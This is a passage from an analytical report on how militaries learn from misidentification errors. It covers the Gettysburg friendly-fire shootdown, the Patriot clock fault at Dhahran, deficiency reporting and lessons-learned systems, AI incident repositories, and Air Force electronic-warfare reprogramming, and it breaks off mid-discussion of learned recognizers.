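According to TWZ, the ship did not properly report the faults up the chain of command. Air Force Times reports that the strike group left the IFF casualties (the Navy's word for equipment failures) essentially unaddressed. When he signed off on the investigation, Wikoff admitted that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group. Each fault may have looked tolerable to whoever knew of it. A restriction would have required someone to know about the IFF trouble, the data link trouble and the group's limited joint training together.

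The faults were also intermittent. A crew can follow a rule for a dead IFF set because the failure is obvious. When a set works at eight and shows stale data at ten, no one can be sure whether the restriction applies unless the order names a trigger, such as two missed replies from known friendly aircraft in an hour. Without a trigger, the watch relied on what investigators called "expectation and false belief" that the systems were working.

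Judging by Kevin Eyer's account, the most serious obstacle was the rule on firing. Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, described the alert state that night in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, published by late February 2025. Ships defending the group under attack had to kill anything "not positively identified as friendly". Under such a rule, an IFF fault makes friendly aircraft targets. Eyer writes that the Gettysburg's missile system would not fire at a target that had returned a valid encrypted reply, but that safeguard depended on the same faulty equipment.

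A little arithmetic shows how much the fault changed the meaning of silence. Suppose, with invented figures, that healthy IFF fails to get a reply from 2% of friendly aircraft, and that hostile missiles never reply. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friend. If faults raise the missed replies to 40%, silence is only 2.5 times as likely from a missile. Bayes' rule turns this ratio into a judgment about one contact:

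odds of hostile after silence = odds before × *P*(silence | hostile) / *P*(silence | friendly)

With four friendly aircraft in the air for every missile, the odds that a contact is hostile are 1 to 4 before the query. If the contact does not reply, the probability that it is hostile is 93% if the equipment is working and 38% if it is faulty. An operator who does not know about the fault sees the same blank on the screen either way and will act as if the probability were about 93%.

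Crews expect other checks to catch what IFF misses, which works only if the checks fail independently. Eyer claims that three kinds of message were getting stuck in the same part of the Aegis software: IFF replies, position reports that friendly aircraft send over Link 16, and reports from operators who identify aircraft by their radar emissions. He also claims that the software reached the ship with these faults and that nobody told the crew. He relies on unnamed informants, and public accounts of the investigation do not confirm that the crew was not told. If he is right, checks that seemed independent could all fail at the same point in the software.

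A restriction would also have been risky, because the strike group was facing real cruise missiles that night and a crew that waits for a second source has less time to stop the next missile. An order limited to the carrier's approach path while jets were landing would have carried less risk, but crews would have needed practice to carry it out. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and an official complained to investigators that their joint sail had lasted two days.

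### What changed after the Gettysburg shootdown

The published record on the equipment is better than in the older cases. The faulty exchange between Aegis and IFF affected ships across the fleet. Officials told TWZ and other reporters in December 2025 that the Navy had spent over $55 million on Aegis deficiencies since the incident and that contractors were repairing the IFF software. They said work on the wider backlog of software faults was continuing.

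This is therefore the clearest of the four cases in which a misidentification led to an equipment repair. The revision delay is unknown because nobody has published when repaired software reached the first ship. The $55 million also covers faults found on more than 30 warships over two years of fighting, so not all of it resulted from the investigation.

The Navy emphasized people much more. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to a lack of integrated training, "forceful backup" on the cruiser and cohesion across the group. The summary does not mention IFF or Link 16. Officials announced 15 training initiatives, and Hakimzadeh wanted dozens of units to receive the report so they could change their own policies. The recommendations from the Truman investigations included better compliance with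 Navy policies, according to WTKR, a local television station. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* adds that a new Office of Warfighting Advantage is to carry lessons from mishaps into training, and that the Gettysburg report was the most heavily redacted of the four on the Truman's deployment.

No interim restriction has become public. Investigators recorded that the airmen who were shot at were upset that "no action was being taken" to prevent another such incident, which suggests they had seen no restriction. One could have existed in classified orders, but if so, the airmen either did not know of it or did not think it was enough.

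Separate tests show that the problems with Aegis went beyond one ship's maintenance. In March 2025, three months after the shootdown, Navy testers ran tracking exercises with a sister cruiser, USS Chosin. *Aegis Modernization Program*, a report by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, describes performance problems both in Aegis and in the network that ships use to pool their radar data. Mechanical and electrical problems aboard the Chosin cut the test period short. The office has too little data to judge the effectiveness of this family of Aegis versions, and its assessment of one recent version is classified. The report does not connect the Chosin's problems to the Gettysburg's, and the faults may have differed. A captain cannot learn from any public test result under what conditions he can trust his own identification system.

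Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson, who runs the Navy's program office for these combat systems, said in April 2026 that continuous fighting had since shortened the time between spotting a gap and sending a fix to a deployed ship, according to Taylor (2026), in *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance*. He credited automated testing, which lets his office judge quickly whether an update is ready. Taylor's account includes no durations, and Dickinson's main example was a new defence against drones. Adding a capability that crews are asking for, as in that example, is easier than telling them to stop trusting one they already have.

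### The F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

Three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, local time, during the American war against Iran. All six airmen ejected safely. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026), U.S. CENTCOM attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, and said the cause was under investigation.

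The account changed a day later, when the *Wall Street Journal*, citing three people familiar with initial reports, reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets. Rogoway (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, could not confirm this but found it plausible. One F-15E had come down on fire without its vertical tails, which suggested to him a small air-to-air missile fired from behind rather than a heavy ground-launched one, as did the survival of all six airmen. A heat-seeking missile would also explain why the crews might have had no warning. The official wording might cover a fighter on an air defence patrol, though most readers will have pictured a missile battery.

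Which limit to revise depends on whether a ground battery or a pilot misidentified the F-15Es. If a battery did, engineers should examine its software and its IFF. If a pilot did, the questions are what he saw, what his radar showed, whether he queried the jets at all, and what his controllers told him. Without a finding on this, nobody outside the inquiry can tell which recognizer, if any, made the error.

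Final findings do not seem to have come out. The US Congressional Research Service lists the three jets as losses to friendly fire but does not establish the cause, according to Valduga's article of 24 September 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Three US F-15Es were destroyed by friendly fire). For comparison, the Army's investigation of an Iranian attack on a US base in Kuwait, at about the same time as these losses, was in the news on 2 December 2026, nine months after the attack. It assigned no blame, according to ABC News' *Army investigation into deadly Kuwait attack stops short of assigning blame* (2026).

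Kuwait's involvement adds a difficulty that the other cases lack. A US inquiry can change American flight routes, codes and warnings to allies, but Kuwait decides when its own pilots and batteries may fire. In its statement, Central Command thanked the Kuwaiti forces for their support but promised nothing about those decisions.

### Whether blaming the crew leaves the limit alone

When investigators find that a crew erred, commanders retrain, reassign or punish its members. The manual can stay as it is, because the finding implies that the equipment would have performed as stated with a competent crew. When investigators find that the equipment fell short, someone has to repair it or narrow its use. A single inquiry can reach both findings, but they go to different offices, and the public usually hears more about the crew's error.

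Some fratricide investigations find only human failings, leaving engineers nothing to correct. In April 2002, two US F-16 pilots bombed Canadian troops in Afghanistan, killing four. *U.S. Pilots Blamed for Friendly Fire Incident* (Kozaryn, 2002) reports that a coalition board attributed the incident to the pilots' failure to exercise flight discipline, with failings in their command as a contributing factor.

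A B-1B bomber's strike in Afghanistan in June 2014, which killed five US soldiers and an Afghan, is less clear-cut. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the controller on the ground was mistaken about the aircraft's targeting capability. The investigating general wrote that the outcome might have been different had the team understood its system's capabilities. This reads as a finding about the crew, but the controller's error was not knowing a limit of the aircraft, whatever the technical documents said. A warning on the checklist that every controller reads before a strike would do more than retraining one controller.

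The Gettysburg inquiry combined the two kinds of finding. Its investigators criticised people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense. A crew relies too much on equipment only when it believes the equipment is more accurate than it is, so this is partly a finding about what the crew had been told. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that the order to fire was wrong because the ship had deficient identification equipment and its watchstanders lacked training.

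Eyer objects that the Navy tends to stop at blaming the captain. He recalls that a staff officer used to call a ship's commander "the sacrificial captain", because blaming one person heads off awkward questions about everything else. What happened after the shootdown only partly supports him. The captain left his post in January 2025. Air Force Times reports that he was relieved, while The Washington Times describes a handover after a standard two-year tour. Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* reports that an official said accountability measures ranged from removing watch qualifications to military-justice procedures, but declined to publish the results. Blaming the crew did not stop the Navy from also paying to repair the software.

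The focus on blame may have drawn attention away from the limit itself. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) notes how often officials stressed that all four mishaps were preventable despite the pressure of combat. Eyer agrees that the shootdown might not have happened had the ship followed its procedures. The dispute is over the remedy. Training is the right one if a competent crew with the same information would have held fire. But if a competent crew that obeyed its rules and had not heard about the IFF fault might still have fired, the rules need a sentence on what to do when IFF degrades. The investigators judged the captain against everything available to him, but the new watch had less information because nobody had told its members about the fault.

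The Navy has published no such limit. Repairing the software removes the faults that engineers found, but a different fault would put another crew in the same position. This evidence only weakly supports the claim that investigations revise stated limits. Investigations led to retraining after the Black Hawk and Gettysburg shootdowns, and to a software repair in the Gettysburg case. Commanders imposed the one restriction that seems to have come within days, on the Patriot launchers, without waiting for an inquiry.

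Investigators would be even more tempted to blame the crew if the system used a learned recognizer. Engineers who examined Aegis could find and fix a faulty exchange of messages, but a learned model that labels a friendly jet as a missile may have no faulty part to find. Without a log of the sensor input, investigators may be able to conclude only that the crew trusted the system too much.

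## Deficiency reports and lessons-learned databases

Most misidentifications never lead to a formal inquiry. Information about them has to go through either deficiency reports, which go to engineers, or lessons-learned systems, which go to the staffs who write tactics, training and orders. Both channels are older than learned recognizers, and most public information about them concerns hardware, hand-coded software and people's conduct. Their rules still show where a report about a learned recognizer would probably stall.

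### How a deficiency report travels

The person who finds a fault, usually a mechanic, an operator or a tester, starts the deficiency report. This originator passes it to a quality office in the unit or on the base, which checks that the report is complete. A screening point then identifies the organisation that manages the item and forwards the report to that organisation's action point. The action point runs the investigation, often handing the technical work to a repair depot or the manufacturer.

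Air Force units report deficiencies under Technical Order 00-35D-54. According to *Deficiency Reporting* (2026), a local instruction for Edwards Air Force Base, the service's main flight-test base, every Air Force organisation must still work within that order's framework. The instruction is dated 22 July 2026 and replaced one from February 2013.

Much of the paperwork for faults in delivered items is based on *Standard Form 368* (2011), which the General Services Administration publishes for use across the federal government. The form has boxes for the item's name, type, part number and serial number, and for the last depot that repaired it. The originator also describes the fault, the circumstances beforehand, the probable cause, any action taken and any recommendations. Most units now enter these details in a web portal. Naval and Air Force aviation units have used the Joint Deficiency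 Reporting System, while the Army's action officers handle these reports in the Product Data Reporting and Evaluation Program (PDREP).

The form has two categories of severity. Category I covers items that could cause loss of life or the catastrophic failure of a major weapon system, and the originator must justify the choice in writing. Everything else is Category II. The Air Force defines Category I somewhat more broadly, including faults that critically restrict combat readiness.

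Originators normally have 24 hours to submit a Category I report and several days to submit a Category II. Under the long-standing joint rules, the action point then has roughly 20 days to answer a Category I report and 30 days to answer a Category II, and it can send an interim reply if the investigation takes longer. These deadlines cover the answer but not the repair, whose timing depends on money, engineers and the date of the next software release.

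An action point can close a case in several ways. The engineers may repair the item or change its design, and ideally the unit confirms that the fix worked. They may be unable to reproduce the fault. They may conclude that the item meets its specification and that the unit wants something the contract didn't require, in which case the report can become a request for an improvement and compete with other requests for money. Or they may agree that the fault is real but leave it alone because the risk looks small or the repair expensive.

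### Why a misidentification fits badly

Suppose the gunner in the dust example fills in the form. He could enter the model version as the part number, if the display shows one. The serial number means little, because every vehicle in the fleet runs the same model. He also has no failed part to send back. When a pump cracks, the unit ships it to the investigators as the "exhibit", and they can cut it open. The closest equivalent here is the sensor image, which the gunner may have no way to save. Under "probable cause" he can enter "dust" as a guess.

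Severity is also hard to assign. Any wrong label from a weapon's recognizer could cause loss of life, so on a strict reading every one belongs in Category I, and a fleet that makes thousands of identifications a day would overwhelm the action point with urgent reports. On a loose reading, an error that the gunner caught belongs in Category II because nobody got hurt. Engineers can't learn from either category whether testers had ever seen that kind of error.

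The main problem is the specification, because a recognizer with an accepted error rate of 2% has not failed when it makes one error, whereas a pump has failed if it leaks. The action point can count an error within the stated limit as part of the permitted 2% and attribute an error outside it to misuse. Either way, it closes the case as "performs as specified".

Closing cases one at a time also hides patterns. For example, 25 crews might each report one wrong label over two months, with 24 of them mentioning dust. Screening staff look for repeated faults, which are fairly easy to find when reports share a part number but harder when they share only a weather condition mentioned in the free text. Crews also don't report correct labels, so engineers can't tell whether the 24 errors in dust came from 100 identifications or 10,000.

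Air Force test teams can open a "watch item" for a suspected deficiency and track it until they have enough data to confirm or drop it. A single misidentification is almost always a watch item. But operational units have less time than testers to follow a suspicion for months, and their equipment seldom records as much.

A crew that wants the limit rewritten may also need a form other than the deficiency report. Soldiers propose changes to Army technical manuals on DA Form 2028, and the Air Force uses AFTO Form 22. If the right remedy is to add a visibility figure next to the words "clear air", a deficiency report goes to the wrong office.

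Deficiency reporting is meant to find items that do not match what the government bought, and its defenders could fairly argue that statistical complaints would clog it. But whether a high error rate in dust is a deficiency depends on the contract. It would be an ordinary deficiency if the contract set a maximum error rate for each condition, including dust. If the contract set only one overall rate, the recognizer could meet it despite a high error rate in dust.

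### Fifteen days in February 1991

The best-documented American example of reporting a fault, fixing it and delivering the fix comes from the Patriot missile system in the Gulf War. The fault was in hand-written code and affected tracking, not identification. The system's computer measured time slightly wrong, and the error grew the longer it ran, until the radar looked in the wrong place for a missile it had already detected. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) is the main public account of how the Army learned of the fault and dealt with it.

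| Date in 1991 | Event | Days since the Israeli data |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February | Army officials receive Israeli data showing lost accuracy after 8 hours of continuous running | 0 |
| 16 February | Modified software is ready | 5 |
| 21 February | The Patriot project office warns users about very long running times | 10 |
| 25 February | A Scud missile hits a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers | 14 |
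| 26 February | The modified software reaches Dhahran | 15 |

Engineers needed about five days to change the code, and the Army needed another ten to get it to Dhahran. Army officials said they had to arrange air and ground transport in the middle of a war. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American advocacy group, says the Army fielded a software update on 21 February, but GAO states that the software reached Dhahran the day after the strike. The Alliance may be confusing the update with the warning message of the same date, or referring to other batteries.

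The warning's failure is more instructive, because a warning can be sent in minutes. The Army warned Patriot users that very long run times could throw off the system's aim, but didn't specify how long was too long. According to GAO, Army officials had assumed that nobody was running a Patriot for more than eight hours at a stretch, but the battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

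The Israeli data showed a measurable loss after eight hours, and restarting the computer, which takes about a minute, set the clock back to zero. The message of 21 February, or one sent ten days earlier, could have included an instruction to restart every eight hours. Nobody had used the Israeli figures to calculate when the system would stop working altogether, which GAO later put at about 20 hours.

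The revision delay was therefore ten days if a vague warning counts as a revision, and 15 days if the change has to be something a crew can act on. At Dhahran, the 15-day revision came one day too late. The earlier warning was vague in the same way as "clear air" in the invented manual.

This is partly hindsight. A crew expecting Scuds might have been reluctant to switch off its radar, even briefly. The project office was also badly informed about how units used the system. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders had decided against attaching portable ones for fear of an unexpected shutdown. The Israelis did use recorders, and the US Army learned of the fault from their data.

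Fifteen days is also close to the best anyone could expect from this path. The data were precise, every battery had the same fault, engineers could reproduce it at will, and the country was at war. A misidentification by a learned recognizer would usually lack the first three advantages.

### Lessons identified and lessons learned

A lessons-learned system accepts almost any observation, so it seems a better place for a remark like "the recognizer is unreliable in dust". The US armed forces share the Joint Lessons Learned Information System (JLLIS), a database that belongs to a programme under the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for Army Lessons Learned at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, founded in 1985, sends teams to collect observations from units and publishes handbooks for other units. NATO's counterpart is the Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre in Lisbon.

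In JLLIS, the invented company would enter an observation describing what happened, why the company thinks it happened, and what it recommends. A lessons manager, usually a staff officer with other duties, then validates the observation by checking that the facts are correct, that the problem is not already in the database under another name, and that it matters beyond one company. A validated observation goes to an office responsible for resolving it, such as the school that trains vehicle crews or the office that buys the recognizer. When that office reports that it has acted, someone should check in an exercise or on the next deployment that the problem is gone before closing the entry.

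NATO distinguishes between a "lesson identified" and a "lesson learned." An observation becomes a lesson identified once analysts have agreed on the cause and proposed a remedy, and a lesson learned only after someone has carried out the remedy and confirmed that it works. Americans commonly use "lesson learned" for both, which makes a database look more successful than it is. Britain's Ministry of Defence more candidly named its database the Defence Lessons Identified Management System.

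The poor performance of the Patriot's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment in exercises had been identified as a lesson, but the problem had still not been corrected when the system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

The weak point for a recognizer is the hand-over between staff officers and engineers. A school can tell crews to confirm every label by eye in dust, but it cannot retrain the model, and a JLLIS entry gives nobody authority over the budget of the office that could. The entry is also mostly prose, while an engineer needs the image, and a contractor's engineer may not have an account on the network that holds the entry. If one crew files a deficiency report about dust and another enters an observation about it in JLLIS, the two records may never be linked.

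Lessons-learned databases can produce the most useful early response, which is a change in what crews do. A deficiency report is meant to establish whether the equipment is at fault, and while engineers argue about that, a tactics staff can tell crews to be careful below a certain visibility. But such advice is usually optional, and it appears in handbooks rather than technical manuals, so a gunner who has read only the manual will not know of it.

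### What audits found

In 1995 Congress's auditors reviewed the lessons-learned programmes of the four services and the Joint Staff and found that units kept repeating many of the same mistakes in major exercises and operations, including some that could lead to friendly fire. The services did not consistently collect important observations, look for trends or check whether corrections had worked. People who could have used the information often did not know how to get it.

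That audit is more than thirty years old, predates JLLIS and drew heavily on training exercises. A later one suggests that a shared database did not solve the problem. In 2015 the same auditors reviewed how the military shared lessons about working with contractors on operations, a subject far from target recognition. They found that staff were not making full use of JLLIS, partly because it was hard to search. This matters for target recognition because an engineer looking for every misidentification in low contrast needs to search by condition, and the people entering the observations may have written "sandstorm", "haze", "brownout" or nothing.

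In the American files on civilian harm in Iraq and Syria, most assessments produced no lesson at all. This points to a gap before any lesson reaches a database.

The systems' benefits are harder to judge. A lesson that prevents an accident leaves little to record, and auditors tend to find the failures. Still, a system cannot be shown to work if its remedies are rarely checked, and auditors criticised that omission in 1995.

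### Faster analysis in the Red Sea

The Navy passed on lessons more directly during its campaign against the Houthis. From October 2023, its warships shot down drones and missiles in the Red Sea, sometimes several in a night. After an engagement, a ship sent recordings from its combat system to the United States, where tacticians and the engineers responsible for the equipment reviewed them. They then sent advice to that ship and to others on their way to the region, for example on how to set the radar against small drones or which missile to use on them.

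Navy officers have said publicly that analysis time fell from weeks to days, and in some cases to a day or two. These figures cover only the analysis, and the Navy has not published the full time between an error and a changed instruction on every ship.

The analysis was quick for several reasons. The combat system recorded data automatically, so nobody had to describe the event on a form. Only a small number of ships carried similar equipment, and the engineers who knew it were waiting for the data. Ground truth was often clear, since a missile diving at a ship is clearly hostile. The analysts could also study successful shots, which showed them how the system performs when it is working, information that a deficiency report lacks.

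Reviewing engagements misses faults that occur when no one fires. If an identification reply is not matched to the right track, or a friendly aircraft stays on the screen as "unknown" until it lands, there is no engagement to review. The faults behind the Gettysburg shootdown went on for weeks without causing an engagement, although the Navy had by then been analysing Red Sea engagements for over a year. Reviewing a sample of ordinary tracks would address this, but it would require far more data, which a ship's satellite link may not have the capacity to send.

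With a learned recognizer, the same loop would still quickly deliver the recordings and perhaps a warning to crews, but it would do much less to shorten the search for the cause.

### Incident repositories for AI

The Pentagon has planned a repository of its own AI incidents as part of its work on responsible AI. There is no public sign that units are filing reports in it, and no published rule on whether a wrong label from a target recognizer would count as an incident. The repository may be running on a classified network, which would help engineers with access but prevent outsiders from judging it.

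Civilian work has made more progress on what to report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares existing definitions, databases and laws and finds little consistency among them. They differ mainly over near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts an alleged "near harm event". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition of an incident and the European Union AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" both require that harm has actually occurred. If the invented gunner recognizes the friendly truck and holds his fire, the event qualifies for the AI Incident Database but does not meet the other two definitions.

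Whether to record near misses matters more for recognizers than for most software, because most recognizer errors harm nobody. Other high-risk industries routinely collect near misses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent practice for AI and warn that hazards may go unseen as a result.

Laws that require incident reports set short deadlines. Under the AI Act, companies must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a death within ten days and other serious incidents within 15. California's SB 53, which covers the most capable general AI models, allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also covers one kind of event before any harm occurs, when a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls. Neither law would cover a vehicle recognizer, because the AI Act exempts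 systems used exclusively for military purposes and SB 53 applies to developers of a different kind of model. The deadlines show how quickly legislators thought companies could report an incident, not how quickly they could repair its cause.

Automatic monitoring will not remove the need for people to report failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in cloud services for generative AI, in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those services run in data centres under constant electronic supervision. A recognizer in a vehicle with an unreliable radio link is monitored much less, so crews presumably have to report a larger share of its failures.

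To remedy this, they propose monitoring guidelines and a standard reporting template. They want organisations to preserve an incident's technical context, such as logs, and its organisational context, including changes made after deployment, documented safeguards and how the system was approved. For a target recognizer, the organisational records would include what the crew had been told about the limit. Standard Form 368 has no box for this information, which was the decisive fact at Dhahran.

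One existing classification would suit military cases. It sorts failures by the system's goal, the technology and the technical cause, and marks each entry as "known" or "potential". Investigators could record the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi as a potential case of recognizer error without asserting a link to Maven.

How to count failures is still unsettled. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model in many separate deployments. If 300 vehicles carry the same recognizer and each mislabels one truck in dust, an engineer would call it one fault, but a commander deciding whether crews should keep using the recognizer would want to know that it had happened 300 times.

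## Electronic warfare reprogramming as a fast version of the path

The US Air Force employs people whose daily job is to correct recognizers using field data. Its combat aircraft carry radar warning receivers, which listen for radar signals and tell the crew what is transmitting, such as a missile battery or a friendly ship. The receiver identifies the source by comparing its signal with a table of signatures. When a crew reports a wrong or missing identification, or intelligence analysts notice that a radar has changed, engineers revise the table, a process the Air Force calls reprogramming. These recognizers are rule-based, though the F-35's manufacturer has begun testing a learned one.

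### How a table identifies a radar

Each entry gives a range for every measurement the receiver takes, including the signal's frequency and the interval between its pulses. In an invented example, the entry for a hostile tracking radar covers 5.20 to 5.40 gigahertz and 200 to 220 microseconds between pulses. An enemy crew retunes the radar to 5.45 gigahertz at 205 microseconds. No entry fits, so the receiver displays the signal as unknown.

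Raising the upper frequency limit to 5.50 gigahertz would cover the new setting, but the entry would then partly overlap the one for a friendly ship's radar, listed at 5.45 to 5.65 gigahertz and 215 to 260 microseconds. If the ship transmitted at 5.47 gigahertz and 217 microseconds, the receiver could identify it as hostile. An engineer can find this overlap by comparing the entries before any aircraft flies, and add a narrow entry for the new setting instead.

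In the F-35, the table is part of a mission data load, a set of files that also controls how the sensors search. According to DOT&E, a laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base builds a separate load for each major region where the aircraft might operate. The region therefore works as a stated limit, because an aircraft with one region's load may not recognize radars that the engineers expected only in another.

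### From a crew's report to a loaded table

The Department of the Air Force's mandatory manual *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021) sets the rules for the whole cycle. When the trigger is an error that a crew noticed, the cycle runs as follows.

1. The crew reports the wrong or missing identification after the mission. An electronic warfare officer in its wing sends an "operational change request" to the wing's parent command, with a copy to a reprogramming centre. Intelligence analysts can also start the cycle without a crew, because a squadron in Texas runs software that flags signals whose measurements have shifted.

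2. The centre asks intelligence analysts whether the odd measurements are a real capability of the enemy system. The centre does not wait for the answer before starting work.

3. Engineers work out, by analysis and laboratory tests, how the equipment responds to the changed signal. With the commands affected, they then choose a response, which can be to do nothing, change tactics, revise the data or software, alter the hardware or buy new hardware.

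4. The centre sends units a "system impact message". It describes what the equipment will now get wrong and recommends an interim correction, such as different tactics.

5. Engineers write the new table and test it in the laboratory, and in flight if necessary. They normally also check that it works with the equipment that loads it into aircraft, but in an emergency they send the data out before doing so.

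6. The centre distributes the table over a classified network. One message explains what will happen if a unit installs the change and what will happen if it does not, and another gives maintenance crews their instructions. The parent command then authorises installation without ordering it. At Luke Air Force Base in Arizona, the operations group commander must also approve before anyone reprograms an aircraft, according to Luke Air Force Base's *LUKEAFBI10-703* (2024).

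7. Within 72 hours of finishing, the unit confirms that it has loaded the table and reports the start and stop times and any problems.

The last step fills a gap in deficiency reporting, where an engineer can close a case without knowing whether the fix reached anyone. The Air Force could use these messages to calculate the time to repair for every change, though it has published no such figures.

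The Air Force does not count a change to mission data alone as a modification of the aircraft, so it requires no modification proposal, but a change to the program that reads that data needs a formal technical order. Reprogramming is fast partly because the designers put the part that changes most often in a file that people can replace without reopening the approval of everything else.

### Warning crews before the fix is ready

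A unit may first learn of the change from the system impact message, which can go out while engineers are still writing the new table. Units sometimes receive several of these messages about one piece of equipment before the corrected data arrive.

Suppose a crew reports an error at hour 0, the centre warns units at hour 6, it releases a new table at hour 30, and the last aircraft receives it at hour 50. The revision delay is six hours, although the repair takes 50. Without the warning, some crews would have trusted a wrong display for 44 more hours.

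The Air Force's message must include an interim recommendation, so it is less likely to be as vague as the 1991 Patriot warning. The watch that took over on the Gettysburg had received no comparable message about its IFF displays.

The arrangement has weak points. Units have to fetch the messages from a classified site, so the centre must also make voice contact for critical ones. According to the manual, heavy message traffic, distance or a unit's lack of access can delay messages or change their order. The manual's section on timing sets goals for releasing the new data but none for sending the warning. Warnings also cannot cover a radar setting that nobody has yet recorded.

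### The urgency classes and their clocks

Every reprogramming message carries one of three priorities:

| Priority | Typical use | Time goal | How the centre works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Combat operations, or a gap that could lead to death, serious injury or extensive damage | Release within 24 hours of validation, depending on complexity | Around the clock, on nothing else |
| Urgent | Crises, or a gap that seriously threatens a mission | Units receive the change within 72 hours of validation, though the command and the centre can negotiate | Normal duty hours, ahead of everything except emergencies |
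| Routine | Minor errors and changes to training data | The next scheduled update | Normal schedule |

These goals cover only part of the time a repair takes. Timing starts when someone has validated the need for a change, so it omits the hours or weeks when crews had seen a wrong identification but not reported it, or had reported it and were waiting for a decision. For an emergency, timing stops at release, before any aircraft has the new table.

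Units have their own targets for the remaining part. The 8th Fighter Wing's *8FWI10-101*, a local instruction, includes a 2007 inspection standard that required maintenance crews to reprogram the first aircraft within two hours of notification. It also bars the command post from leaving emergency or urgent messages on an answering machine. The pace is very different for routine changes. At Luke, several months can pass between messages.

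### The F-35s near Ukraine

Twelve F-35s from Hill Air Force Base in Utah arrived in Germany on 16 February 2022, eight days before Russia invaded Ukraine. They patrolled NATO's eastern edge and recorded radar signals without crossing the border. Their wing commander, Colonel Craig Andrle, described one failure in a March 2023 interview with Air Force Times, published by Defense News as *The US Air Force sent F-35s to defend NATO* (2023).

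Intelligence had located an SA-20, NATO's name for a version of Russia's S-300 air defence system, and Andrle was sure it was there. "But now my jet doesn't ID it as such," he said. He thought the battery might be using a war reserve mode, signal characteristics that a military doesn't transmit in peacetime so that nobody can record them. The F-35 flagged the object, and airmen updated the data and loaded it back into the jet. After that, NATO aircraft could identify and locate the system.

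In this unusual case, a recognizer's error in the field led to its correction without anyone being hurt. The aircraft had recorded the signal, and intelligence independent of the recognizer identified the source. Without that intelligence, a crew would have known only that the signal was unidentified, not that it came from a long-range missile battery.

The evidence is one commander's recollection, a year later, of a case he offered as an example. He did not say how long the update took or whether other units received a warning in the meantime.

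### How fast updates arrive now

Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025) reports that during the Cold War the cycle could take weeks to months, because the signal had to go back to a laboratory and the fix had to return to the field. Scheduled updates were also infrequent, with the Air Force historically reprogramming "maybe annually or semi-annually", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*.

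The Air Force set up the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing in 2021 partly to speed up reprogramming. In September 2023 its commander, Colonel Josh Koslov, said, "Our goal, our moonshot, is three hours" (C4ISRNET, *Spectrum Warfare Wing's Koslov eyes fast retooling for wicked threats*, 2023). Nine months later he claimed that more than half of the roughly 70 systems the wing supports met that goal (C4ISRNET, *US Air Force says it's on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates*, 2024).

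Breaking Defense interpreted the three hours as starting when the wing receives intelligence on a new threat. If so, they exclude the time needed to notice and record the signal. They may also exclude some of the analysis, since Koslov had said in 2023 that engineers and intelligence staff needed time to "crack the code" of the hardest threats. He did not name the systems that met the three-hour target. Older equipment with its own data formats probably takes longer.

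Koslov made the claim after the wing's first internal exercise. *Rapid Raven 24-1*, the wing's own account by Aronson, describes how the exercise began with an emergency change request about a complex new emitter and how participants recorded their timelines. The Air Force has not published those timelines, so outsiders can't check the three-hour figure, which is a commander's summary of his own unit's performance. The 2021 manual has a 24-hour goal for emergencies, so the three-hour requirement that Koslov attributed to an Air Force instruction presumably comes from a later or classified document.

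Trimble's *Rapid Electronic Warfare Update System Set For F-35 Test* reports waits of days or weeks for F-35 updates and a hope of reducing them to hours. DOT&E reported that the laboratory at Eglin began building a new set of files in the summer of 2017 and would need 12 to 15 months to deliver a fully verified load for the aircraft's main operational test. That time isn't directly comparable with three hours, because it covers a full set of files and thorough testing, while the three-hour update may have changed only a single entry. Still, the difference suggests how much checking an urgent update leaves out.

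The laboratory's equipment also limited the checking. In its report for 2020, DOT&E found that each of the laboratory's two test lines had eight high-quality channels for simulating enemy radars, though the F-35 program's own study had recommended 16 to 20. The program office had also cut funding for flight tests of new loads. So a crew could receive an update promptly and still be the first to try it against a realistic number of radars.

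The Air Force has tried to decide more deliberately how much checking each change needs. Air Combat Command's *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming* describes a faster process based on a risk matrix for mission data. This process presumably lets engineers release low-risk edits after fewer tests.

### What would carry over to a learned recognizer

The table lets an engineer predict which identifications an edit might change. A signal that fits neither the old nor the new version of an edited entry keeps its label, so testers can concentrate on signals that fit at least one version.

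A neural network, the usual kind of learned recognizer, offers no such guarantee. It computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest:

label(*x*) = the class *c* with the highest score *f*(*c*, *x*; *θ*)

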